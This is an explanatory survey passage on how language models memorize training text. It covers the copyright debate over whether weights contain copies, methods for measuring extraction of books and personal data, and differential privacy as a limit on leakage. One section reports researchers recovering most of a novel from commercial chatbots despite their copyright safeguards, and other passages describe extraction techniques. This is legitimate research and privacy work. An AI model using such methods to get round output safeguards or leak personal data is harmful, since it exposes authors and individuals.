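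One response is to treat extraction purely as evidence, so that the new method revealed a copy that was already there. Lemley and Cooper describe memorization this way, as a fact about the weights whether or not anyone can extract the text. But then the difficulty of extracting a work is only weak evidence that the model contains no copy, and their conclusion about the works in the middle loses much of its support.

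Alternatively, the definition of a copy could include ease of retrieval. The statute leaves some room for this, since it covers works that people can perceive "with the aid of a machine". Judges would then have to decide what counts as the machine, including the decoding method, the length of the prompt, the number of attempts and the date. Lemley and Cooper don't specify these, so two judges could apply the same test to the same weights and disagree.

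### The case for looking only at outputs

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that memorization is the wrong thing to test. They accept that it has some bearing on copying, but say it is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. They also deny that current extraction experiments show that a model contains a copy, but they don't claim that no model can contain one. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, stores its training data and labels new items by comparing them with it.

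They argue that the presence of information matters less than whether people can retrieve it. A PDF is a copy because standard software turns it back into the document. An encrypted PDF arguably isn't a copy if nobody has the key, even though it contains the same information. They say extraction differs from opening a PDF because researchers bring prior knowledge to it, for instance by prompting a model with passages from *The Great Gatsby* to obtain more of the book. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan of someone looking at it. The scan contains information about the picture, but this doesn't establish that the person's brain contains a copy of it.

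Lemley and Cooper reply that the brain-scan comparison fails because a separate system turns the scan into a picture, whereas in extraction the model under study produces the text itself. A properly controlled experiment also rules out the prompt as the source. This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that extraction reveals memorization, but it doesn't address the point about the encrypted PDF, where the presence of the information isn't in dispute.

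That point is close to Lemley and Cooper's test, because both make whether a copy exists depend on how easily someone can recover the work. It also has the same instability, since the encrypted file would presumably become a copy once someone published the key. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to classify particular results. The *Harry Potter* result is difficult for Haviv and colleagues, because ordinary decoding software returns nearly the whole novel from a few opening words, much as a PDF reader would.

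Haviv and colleagues also rely on US rulings that require a deliberate act by the person who makes a copy. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit held that cable subscribers made the copies when they recorded programmes on equipment run by the cable company. By analogy, the user who writes the prompt makes the copy, and the developer doesn't. But the ruling concerned who had made the recordings, which were plainly copies. Lemley and Cooper accept that a judge might excuse a developer on similar grounds, because no one at the company decided to retain any particular book.

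Haviv and colleagues propose assessing the risk that a model's outputs infringe copyright, rather than testing for memorization. An evaluator would ask whether an output is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal, whether it persists across varied prompts, and whether similar output would arise without access to the original. This would help with fictional characters, because an image model can produce a recognisable Super Mario in a picture that resembles no single training image. The picture may infringe even though a search for memorized images would miss it. The approach would also avoid false alarms over memorized material that copyright barely protects, such as stock product images.

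Lemley and Cooper sympathize with this as policy and would prefer a rule about outputs, but they doubt that it describes current US law. Courts have protected unpublished letters, so a work needn't reach the public to be fixed. The same definition of fixation applies to infringing copies. They also reject the claim that models mostly memorize generic material, since they and others have extracted creative works verbatim. Haviv and colleagues' evaluation could still help a developer reduce the risk of infringing outputs, whatever courts decide about the weights.

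### What follows if the weights are a copy

If the weights contain a copy of a novel, or of more than a trivial part of it, every new copy of the weights also copies that text. A company that downloads an open-weight model to its own server would then infringe, subject to any defence, even if it used the model only to summarise invoices. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also copy their models internally, but they don't distribute the weights widely. Open-weight developers could therefore face greater liability for the same amount of memorization. Lemley and Cooper say this makes little sense as policy but seems to follow from a strict application of the law.

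A finding on appeal that the weights are a copy could also help Getty and other copyright owners act against models trained abroad. Getty could not pursue its training claim in London without evidence of training in the UK, but if the weights were an infringing copy, importing them could be unlawful wherever the training took place.

*The New York Times* has asked a US court to order the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles. Lemley and Cooper see good reasons for judges to refuse. Removing only the infringing text, as a compromise, is very difficult and perhaps impossible to do completely once a model is trained, and the attempt can damage the model's other abilities.

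To license the memorized works, a developer would have to know which ones they are. Cooper and colleagues used more than a year of processor time to test Llama models on about 0.1% of the books in Books3, a collection of roughly 200,000 pirated ebooks. Books3 is only a small part of Llama's training data. A developer could test the books of an author who complains, but couldn't feasibly compile a full list of memorized works in advance.

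A developer could still avoid liability. It might argue that a copy nobody can practically extract is too trivial to count, although Lemley and Cooper acknowledge that no court has yet applied the *de minimis* doctrine this way. It could also claim fair use. The US rulings that accepted this defence for training would help, especially if the memorized text never reaches users and only influences how the model writes other things. But the model, unlike the training data, is usually a commercial product, and commercial purpose has counted for more in fair use since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*.

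## Measuring how readily a memorized text can be extracted

Under Lemley and Cooper's functional test, whether a model contains a copy of a book depends on how much effort someone needs to extract it. Computer scientists first measured this with a yes-or-no test on a single output. Many now use probabilities instead, and have found that a model can memorize far more text than anyone could realistically extract.

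### The standard yes-or-no test

Researchers call the standard test discoverable extraction. They take 100 tokens of text from the training data and give the model the first 50, known as the prefix. If the model continues with exactly the other 50, known as the suffix, the passage counts as extracted. The model normally uses greedy decoding, so each passage needs only one attempt. Google and Meta have reported results from tests of this kind when releasing new models. The lengths are a convention, and some researchers have used prefixes of 32 or 500 tokens.

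Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, showed that this yes-or-no test can miss passages that are easy to extract. In one example, they prompted the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia with the start of a passage from its training data. The model's most probable token was correct for the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but the next correct token was only the second most probable. Greedy decoding therefore produced a different token and the output diverged from the original, so the test records the passage as not extractable. With the correct token at that point, the most probable token would have been correct at every remaining step. When sampling from the 40 most probable tokens, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix.

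### Counting attempts

Someone who fails to extract a passage can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Solving for n gives the number of attempts needed for any desired chance of success:

attempts needed = log(1 − desired chance) ÷ log(1 − p)

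If each attempt has a 0.001 probability of extracting a passage, a 95% chance of extracting it at least once takes log 0.05 ÷ log 0.999, or about 2,995 attempts. The first success takes 1,000 attempts on average, but 1,000 attempts give only a 63% chance of extracting the passage. When the extraction probability is small, a 95% chance takes about three times the average number of attempts.

| Extraction probability per attempt | Average attempts to first success | Attempts for a 95% chance |
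|---|---|---|
| 35% (the *Great Gatsby* quotation in the 30-billion-parameter Llama) | 3 | 7 |
| 16.2% (the Pythia passage) | 6 | 17 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 10⁻²¹ | 10²¹ | about 3 × 10²¹ |

Hayes and colleagues turned this into a definition. A passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n attempts produce it at least once with probability p or more. Here p is the overall chance, such as 95%, rather than the chance per attempt. Fixing n and p makes this a threshold definition again. The underlying graded quantity is the extraction probability per attempt, from which one can calculate the result for a different number of attempts.

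A researcher who has the passage and the model's weights can calculate the extraction probability by running the model over the text once and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the correct tokens, rather than making thousands of attempts. Hayes and colleagues checked this calculation by sampling 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the predicted and observed success rates matched.

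They then tested 10,000 passages from the emails of the energy company Enron, which are in Pythia's training data. With greedy decoding, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia reproduced 1.3% of them. With sampling and unlimited attempts, the figure rose to 9.04%. This is the maximum, because sampling only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step can't produce a passage that contains any other token. For the 12-billion-parameter version, the two figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

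Greedy decoding can also overstate what ordinary users will see. If one counts only passages that are 99.9% certain to appear, sampling from the smaller model takes more than 169 attempts per passage to match the greedy figure. With fewer than ten attempts, almost no passages meet that standard.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between models. In the greedy test, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size with the same training data. With sampling, GPT-Neo leaked more at every number of attempts. Most chatbots sample, so a company that used the greedy figures to choose the safer model would probably have picked the wrong one.

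Hayes and colleagues deliberately don't say what n and p should be, because a risk that is tolerable for a stock phrase may be intolerable for personal data. They suggest estimating how many queries an attacker could make, and note that a company can cap this number by restricting how often people query the model. This seems reasonable for a hosted chatbot with few determined attackers, but it doesn't help with downloaded weights, because anyone who has them can query the model as often as their hardware allows.

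A limit per user also does little to limit the total across all users. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues consider a case where a million users independently give a model the same prefix. If the extraction probability is 0.1%, about a thousand of them will receive the passage.

The same probability of extraction can matter more for some kinds of content than for others, because the person making the attempts has to recognise a success. A thief can check credit card numbers elsewhere, so one correct number among a thousand outputs is valuable. But someone trying to extract a paragraph from a novel they don't own can't tell which of a thousand plausible outputs is the real one.

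### Allowing for small changes

Exact matching is too strict for novels. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) extends extraction probability to near-verbatim text. In one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, a typical output from Llama 2 70B differed from the training copy only by a space after a dash. The probability of an exact match was below 0.1%, but the probability of a match that allowed for such differences was at least 77.7%.

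The researchers accept an output as near-verbatim if inserting, deleting or replacing at most five tokens would turn it into the original 50-token suffix. The near-verbatim extraction probability is the total probability of all acceptable versions. For another *Gatsby* passage, the 13-billion-parameter version of the first Llama had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact text. Its greedy output was a slightly different version with a probability of 14.8%. Summing over the acceptable versions the researchers found gave a near-verbatim probability of at least 71.6%, five times the exact figure.

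A passage has too many near-copies to add up all their probabilities. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a 50-token passage in at most two places. Estimating the total by sampling is slow, because a reliable estimate of a probability near 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples per passage. Cooper and colleagues use a form of beam search that keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and records their exact probabilities. They then add up the probabilities of the finished texts that are within five edits of the original. This takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. The result is a lower bound on the total, because the search discards some texts that would have qualified.

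They applied four combinations of these methods to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the published training data of the model OLMo 2 32B. The table gives the share of passages that counted as extracted.

| Decoding method | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Sampling, with at least a 0.1% chance per attempt | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The highest figure is about four times the lowest, even though the model and the passages are the same. A claim that a model reproduces some percentage of its training data therefore means little without the decoding method and the number of edits allowed.

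The near-verbatim figures are the more relevant ones for copyright, and the exact ones for phone numbers.

### Separating memorization from predictability

A fluent model will sometimes correctly complete a passage it has never seen. In their work on first principles, Cooper and colleagues give a deliberately extreme illustration. They asked the chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 3,000 from after its training ended. It repeated 70.1% of the first group exactly and 70.6% of the second. Someone who tested only the first group might have reported a very high extraction rate.

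Their remedy is to let matched controls determine how high a passage's probability must be before anyone can claim that the model memorized it. The test has five steps:

1. Choose the passages to test, along with control passages that the model can't have seen but that share their source, format and length. For Wikipedia, the controls can be entries written after the training data was collected.
2. Decide in advance on a tolerable false-positive rate, meaning how often the test may wrongly claim that the model memorized an unseen passage.
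3. Calculate the generation probability of every control, using the same kind of prompt and the same decoding method as for the passages under test.
4. Rank the controls and read off the threshold. With 999 controls and a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest probability among them.
5. Claim memorization only for passages whose probability is strictly above the threshold.

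Suppose one of the tested passages was never in the training data. If the controls are well matched, the passage is effectively one more draw from the same pool, so it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when ranked with the 999 controls. To beat the tenth-highest control, it must rank in the top ten, which has a probability of 1%. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works or on why some unseen passages are easy to predict.

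The false-positive rate applies to each passage separately. Someone who tests 10,000 unseen passages at a rate of 1% should expect about 100 false positives, which matters if a plaintiff searches a large catalogue and presents only the hits. The guarantee also depends on how closely the controls match the tested passages. If the controls are harder to predict for reasons other than memorization, such as their subject, the threshold will be too low. If a control quotes older text, the model may have memorized the quotation, which would make the threshold too high.

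Cooper and colleagues ran the test on OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 controls from 2024. They first used greedy decoding and exact matching, with 50-token prefixes and two suffix lengths.

| Length of suffix | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor from the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

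About a quarter of the apparent extraction at 10 tokens would be expected even for text the model had never seen. At 50 tokens, the baseline for unseen text comes from a single control, which turned out to contain text from the training data. The 50-token test finds far fewer matches, but nearly all of them are evidence of memorization.

When memorization is judged by sampling probabilities at a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the share of training passages that the model demonstrably memorized, after subtracting that rate, was 1.06% for 10-token suffixes and 2.64% for 50-token ones. The 10-token test therefore provides less evidence of memorization, even though it appeared to show ten times as much leakage with greedy decoding.

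How extraction is measured matters in court. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) writes that actual and prospective plaintiffs have asked him about *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a study by Xinyue Liu and colleagues that reports extracting large parts of copyrighted books after fine-tuning. He argues that the headline results are invalid because the study counts very short matches, uses prompts that may give away the text, and has no controls. He also objects that it doesn't report what the experiments cost, which affects whether anyone would use the method instead of buying the book. Cooper co-authored most of the leading work on these measures, so he is judging a rival study partly by standards he helped set. But the Wikipedia results support his concern about short matches, and the missing controls would be a serious gap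 by any standard.

### Two cut-offs on one scale

Cooper and colleagues compare a whole book with a later one by the same author, because a single book offers no population of passages to sample from. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, which is in its training data, and used his 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets* as the control. They removed quotations of older material from the control, found the highest probability of any remaining 50-token passage, and rounded it up to 10⁻²¹ to set a threshold. A passage of *The Da Vinci Code* above this threshold is more probable than any passage of new prose in a comparable book that the model never saw.

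By this standard, the model has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. This coverage rate is the share of the book's characters that fall within at least one qualifying 50-token suffix. Coverage was 53.3% for Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% for Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, each with its own control. Only one passage from Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct* exceeded the threshold.

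Far less of *The Da Vinci Code* could be extracted in practice. With an illustrative budget of 100,000 queries per passage and a required 95% chance of success, Cooper and colleagues find that 12.3% of the novel is extractable verbatim and 18.7% near-verbatim. The budget applies to each passage separately, and the user must already have the 50 tokens that come before it, so these figures don't mean that someone could obtain an eighth of the book with 100,000 queries in total.

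By the attempts formula, a 95% chance of extracting a passage within 100,000 queries corresponds to an extraction probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per query. For the novel, a probability above 10⁻²¹ is evidence that the model memorized the passage, but somebody making 100,000 queries could expect to extract it only if the probability is above 3 × 10⁻⁵. More than half of the book, counted by exact matches, lies between these two cut-offs, which are more than sixteen orders of magnitude apart. The earlier study of books used a threshold of 0.1%, which is close to the upper cut-off, so that study understates how much the models memorized.

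Passages above the lower cut-off also vary in how strongly they indicate memorization. When Cooper and colleagues raised the cut-off by a factor of 100,000, to 10⁻¹⁶, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still counted as memorized. Most of the text originally counted was therefore well above the lower cut-off.

The lower cut-off is a measurement that depends on the choice of control, while the upper one is a judgment about who might try to extract the text and how much effort they would make. Cooper and colleagues don't claim that 100,000 is the right budget for law or policy.

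The definition of extractable memorization also allows decoding methods other than sampling, provided they require comparable resources. A passage that beam search returns therefore counts as extractable for anyone who can run beam search. The functional test does not specify whether such a passage counts.

### Whole books

A model's average extraction rate is a poor predictor of how much of a particular book can be extracted. In a study of 200 books and 14 open-weight models, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but nearly all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. This difference matters in copyright suits, which concern specific works, because defendants sometimes cite low averages to argue that memorization is a rare fault.

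With 50-token prefixes and a minimum extraction probability of 0.1%, the passages extractable from Llama 3.1 70B covered about 96.3% of the first *Harry Potter* novel. The table shows how coverage changes as the required probability rises, with *Sandman Slim* as the contrasting case.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
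| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models had Books3 in their training data, but most of the 200 books had coverage below 2% in Llama 3.1 70B, so including a book doesn't guarantee that a model will memorize it. The popular books in the sample tended to be memorized most, perhaps because the web contains many copies and quotations of them.

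Even when short extracts cover most of a book, the model may not be able to generate the whole book in one run. To get their near-exact copy of *Harry Potter*, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" from the first line. The model wrote 50 tokens at a time using beam search, and a short program fed the model's output back as the next prompt. After that, the only text added from outside was a chapter heading whenever the model would otherwise have stopped at the end of a chapter. The result had a similarity of 0.992 to the original, where 1 means identical. The researchers call this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

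The figures are low for most books by the plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* is an exception. This is consistent with the finding in that case that no expert extracted more than 50 tokens, because each success in these experiments is also only 50 tokens long.

Coverage can also reflect text that the author didn't write. Microsoft's Phi 4, whose training data didn't include whole copyrighted books, still reproduced four short stretches of Coates's book. They were famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama. The model had memorized them, almost certainly from other sources. A plaintiff would need to remove such passages before using a coverage figure as evidence that a model copied her expression.

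### Commercial chatbots

Researchers can't usually run these calculations on commercial systems, because the companies don't release the weights or let customers see the probabilities of all the tokens. They can still prompt a system for the text of a book and measure how much of it the system reproduces. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems this way in August and September 2025. All four had safeguards intended to prevent the output of copyrighted text.

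In the most successful run for each system, they recovered the following shares of the first *Harry Potter* novel:

| System | Share recovered near-verbatim |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

These percentages count only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 matching words, in the same order as in the book. Ahmed and colleagues chose this rule to exclude chance matches, though it also misses some genuine ones. The only text they supplied from the book was a short opening snippet, so matches this long can't have come from the prompts.

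The researchers used different settings for each of the four systems and reported the best result, so the figures don't rank the systems by risk. Each figure is also the amount recovered in a single run, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would get the same text. *Harry Potter* is again unusual. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less, though they recovered nearly all of two of those books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

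The results show that safeguards on a finished product are not evidence that the weights contain little of a book. A developer can limit how much of the text users see without changing what the model has memorized, and someone may later find a way to extract the memorized text.

### What extraction tests miss

For a fixed prompt and decoding method, a researcher with the weights can calculate the probability of an exact passage, but no one can try every prompt. For Llama 3.1 70B, extractable passages covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Both figures are correct, and either side in a lawsuit could cite the one that helps its case. The larger figure measures memorization better, but someone who needs 800 tokens of the book to obtain the next 50 poses little threat to its sales.

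How readily text can be extracted also depends on how the model generates it. Diffusion language models start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, in no fixed order. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) extended the (n, p) definition to these models and found that exact recovery of training text generally becomes more likely as the number of steps increases. For a fixed order of filling in the blanks, they proved that dividing the process into finer steps can't reduce the probability of exact recovery, assuming that more correct context never makes the remaining tokens harder to recover. In one example, a model reproduced an email address with the maximum number of steps but got it wrong when it filled in everything at once. The same model can therefore fall above or below a fixed threshold depending on the number of steps,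 which the operator chooses for speed.

Extraction tests give only a lower bound on total leakage, because another prompt or method might always extract more. An upper bound has to come from how the developer trained the model, as with differential privacy. The same limitation applies when extraction tests are used as evidence that a developer has fixed the problem. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses extraction probabilities on four copyrighted books to evaluate a method for suppressing memorized text in an already trained model. Lower probabilities afterward show that the text is harder to extract with the prompts tested, but the weights may still contain it.

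All these measures also depend on matching the original wording. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026), which studies how surrounding text affects extraction, states that it measures the probability of a specific continuation rather than whether the model discloses information about a person or thing. A chatbot could tell a stranger where someone lives, or explain every step of a dangerous procedure, and still score close to zero because it used its own words.

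*Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorization, provides a partial test of memorization beyond exact output. Its developers took pairs of sentences with the same meaning and put one of each pair into the training data. After as few as four repetitions, the models assigned the training version a higher probability than the alternative more often than chance. Comparing two known wordings this way can reveal a trace of training that a generation test would miss, but it doesn't measure whether a model would convey the same content in a third wording.

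## Differential privacy as an upper limit on leakage

Differential privacy (DP) restricts what anyone could learn about a single record by any method, so it provides an upper limit on leakage that extraction tests can't. Training a model with DP usually makes it less capable.

### The definition

DP requires some randomness in training, so that the same data could produce many different sets of weights. The definition compares two data sets that are identical except that one contains a certain record and the other doesn't. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, call training (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for every such pair of data sets and every set S of possible results:

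P(result in S with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S without the record) + δ

The bound must also hold with "with" and "without" swapped. The constant e is about 2.718, so the factor e^ε is 1 at ε = 0, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 7.4 at ε = 2. If ε and δ were both zero, the record would make no difference to the model. The small number δ allows for rare results whose probability ratio exceeds e^ε. Abadi and colleagues prefer δ to be smaller than one divided by the number of records. Otherwise, a program that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition while exposing at least one record on average.

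The definition directly limits membership inference. Suppose someone uses a model trained on a clinic's records to guess whether a certain patient is among them. If S is the set of models that would lead this person to answer yes, the chance of a correct yes is at most e^ε times the chance of a false yes, plus δ. At ε = 2, a method that gives a false yes 1% of the time can detect a patient who is in the data at most 7.4% of the time, ignoring δ. If presence and absence are equally likely beforehand, no method can be right more than 88% of the time.

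The limit holds for any number of prompts, because S can be any set of results, including all the models from which a particular person would extract a secret after a billion prompts. This follows from a general property called post-processing. As *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it, further computation on a private result can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the data again. Abadi and colleagues allow for an attacker who has the weights, knows exactly how training worked and may even control all the other records.

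Using the data again weakens the guarantee. If a developer trains two models on the same records with ε = 2 each, the guarantee for the pair is only ε = 4. If a chatbot searches the original records while composing an answer, the guarantee for its weights doesn't cover what it finds.

### How private training works

In ordinary training, software repeatedly takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each weight to improve the model's predictions. The standard private method, DP-SGD, changes this procedure:

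1. Draw a batch at random, giving every record the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient, which means shrinking it to a maximum length C if it is longer. With C = 1, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to a tenth of its size, while one of length 0.4 stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and divide by the batch size.
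5. Adjust the weights accordingly, then repeat with a new batch.
6. Account for the privacy loss over all the steps, which gives the final ε for a chosen δ.

Clipping limits how far one example can move the weights in a single step, and the noise obscures a movement of that size. The model can still learn a pattern that thousands of examples share, because their gradients add up while the amount of noise stays the same.

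Better accounting can lower the guaranteed ε without changing the model. Abadi and colleagues give the example of a run of 10,000 steps, each using a random 1% of the data, with noise four times the clipping limit and δ = 10⁻⁵. The best earlier accounting method gave an upper limit on ε of about 9.34, while theirs gave about 1.26, which reduces the factor e^ε from roughly 11,400 to 3.5. A published ε is therefore the lowest limit that someone has proved, and the true leakage may be smaller.

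### The limit on extraction

Suppose one training record contains a random secret, and someone with access to the model makes a single final guess at it. If the developer had left that record out, the model would reveal nothing about the secret beyond what the other records show. The chance of a correct guess would then be some baseline value. Now let S be the set of results that lead to a correct guess. The definition gives:

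chance of extraction ≤ e^ε × baseline + δ

*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves a more general version for someone who can send unlimited prompts before submitting a list of guesses. The baseline is the chance that the best list of that length, made without help from the record, would contain the secret. The paper also constructs a mechanism that reaches the limit, so no tighter limit holds without further assumptions.

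The baseline chance of guessing a random six-digit code in one try is one in a million. The table shows how high that chance can rise for different values of ε if δ is small enough to ignore.

| ε | Factor e^ε | Best accuracy at guessing membership from even odds | Highest chance of extracting the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7 in a million |
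| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 7.4 in a million |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 0.3% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 99.9999% | no limit |

At ε = 14, the formula gives 1.2, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Che and colleagues also have a tighter formula, but it lowers the limit only to 99.9999%.

These figures differ from the extraction probabilities in the previous section, which apply to each attempt and add up over repeated attempts. At ε = 2, the limit of 7.4 in a million is the total chance that one final guess succeeds, however many prompts come before it. Someone who can check guesses elsewhere, as a thief can with card numbers, gets more than one guess. With 1,000 guesses at the six-digit code, the baseline rises to one in a thousand and the limit at ε = 2 rises to 0.74%. At ε = 8, there is no useful limit for that many guesses.

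In practice δ isn't always negligible. With δ = 10⁻⁵, as in Abadi and colleagues' example, the limit at ε = 2 rises from 7.4 to about 17 in a million, and more than half of the new limit comes from δ.

### What counts as one record

The unit of privacy is whatever the developer counts as one record, such as a text sequence, a document or a person. A hospital that treats each clinical note as a record protects a patient with one note much better than a patient with thirty.

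Differential privacy protects a secret less when it appears in more records. Removing one of those records can change the probability of extraction by a factor of up to e^ε, so a secret in k records has a guarantee of only k × ε, a property known as group privacy. If the six-digit code appears in five records and ε = 2, the total is 10 and the probability of extraction is at most e¹⁰ divided by a million, or about 0.022. In seven records, the total is 14, and the simple formula gives no limit because e¹⁴ divided by a million exceeds 1. Che and colleagues' tighter formula, applied one record at a time, still allows a success rate of up to about 89%.

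The allowance δ also grows with repetition. At ε = 2, five copies multiply it by about 3,400. A δ of 10⁻¹⁰ would still be negligible, but a δ of 10⁻⁵ would become 0.034, which is larger than the rest of the limit.

A developer can avoid this problem by making each person the unit and limiting the combined influence of everything that person contributed. This requires knowing which records belong to whom. That may be feasible for messages typed on a phone, but it is very difficult for web pages, where one person's number can appear on pages written by others. A per-sequence guarantee also gives weak protection to a much-quoted novel or a hazardous procedure that many sources describe.

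### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights trained from scratch with DP. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), ε is at most 2.0 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google trained the model on the same 13-trillion-token collection as its earlier model Gemma 2 27B.

A sequence can hold several short documents or part of a long one. Some documents entered the training mixture as many as seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee. For a six-digit code in a document, the limit could therefore be 7.4 in a million, or there could be practically no limit, depending on how many times Google's software included that document. Most sources contributed each document fewer than three times.

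In Google's blog post introducing VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally provide the fact if many sequences contain information about it. They add that a per-user guarantee would be better where the data is clearly linked to individual users.

Google tested VaultGemma on about one million samples of its training data, using 50-token prefixes and suffixes, and detected no memorization, even when it counted outputs that differed from the original by up to 10%. All the earlier Gemma models in the comparison showed some memorization.

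The samples were spread evenly across the sources, so most probably did not have many copies. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead chose about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly in one attempt, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. With five attempts, VaultGemma completed 9.8%.

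This doesn't contradict Google's guarantee, which is weak for repeated text. By the simple formula, the published ε and δ give no limit once a string appears in 13 sequences, however hard it is to guess. The Pile isn't VaultGemma's training data, so the number of copies the model saw is unknown. Diwan and colleagues also had no matched controls from after the model's training. However, they excluded repetitive text, and one completed passage was half of a long random-looking code, which is hard to explain by predictability. They also obtained details of real people from two of 200 simple prompts, but they say this isn't calibrated evidence of memorization.

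The guarantee came with a large loss of quality. The table compares VaultGemma's percentage scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without DP, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
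| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 probably overstates somewhat how much DP reduces performance, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 design and training recipe. The gap is widest on trivia, as one would expect if the model learns facts poorly when they appear in few sequences.

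VaultGemma still seems to be the largest openly released language model trained from scratch with DP, and researchers were using it as their example as late as the end of 2026. Google has since been promoting private fine-tuning, for instance in engineer Amer Sinha's conference talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026). VaultGemma's guarantee covers only the original training data, so fine-tuning needs its own. Noor, Lyu and Jiang fine-tuned VaultGemma without DP on data that included email addresses and phone numbers, and could then extract 45.8% of the items that appeared 50 times (*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, 2026).

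### Measured leakage and the promised ε

Noor and colleagues also tested private fine-tuning. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four models with one to two billion weights, repeating each item between one and 50 times. They then prompted the models with the text that preceded each item. Without DP, Gemma 2 2B reproduced 46.9% of the items that appeared five times and 88.1% of those that appeared ten times. With DP at ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, none of the four models reproduced any item in 9,600 greedy tests, or when the researchers sampled ten outputs per item.

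For these values, the group privacy formula gives no limit for a secret in four or more records, so the measured leakage at 50 copies was far below what the guarantee allows. This is encouraging, but the researchers didn't try stronger attacks, and the private models had also learned much less from their data, which itself reduces leakage. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers, VaultGemma's accuracy after private fine-tuning was 32.4%, about what random guessing would achieve. Gemma 2 2B reached 73.8%, down from 86.5% without DP.

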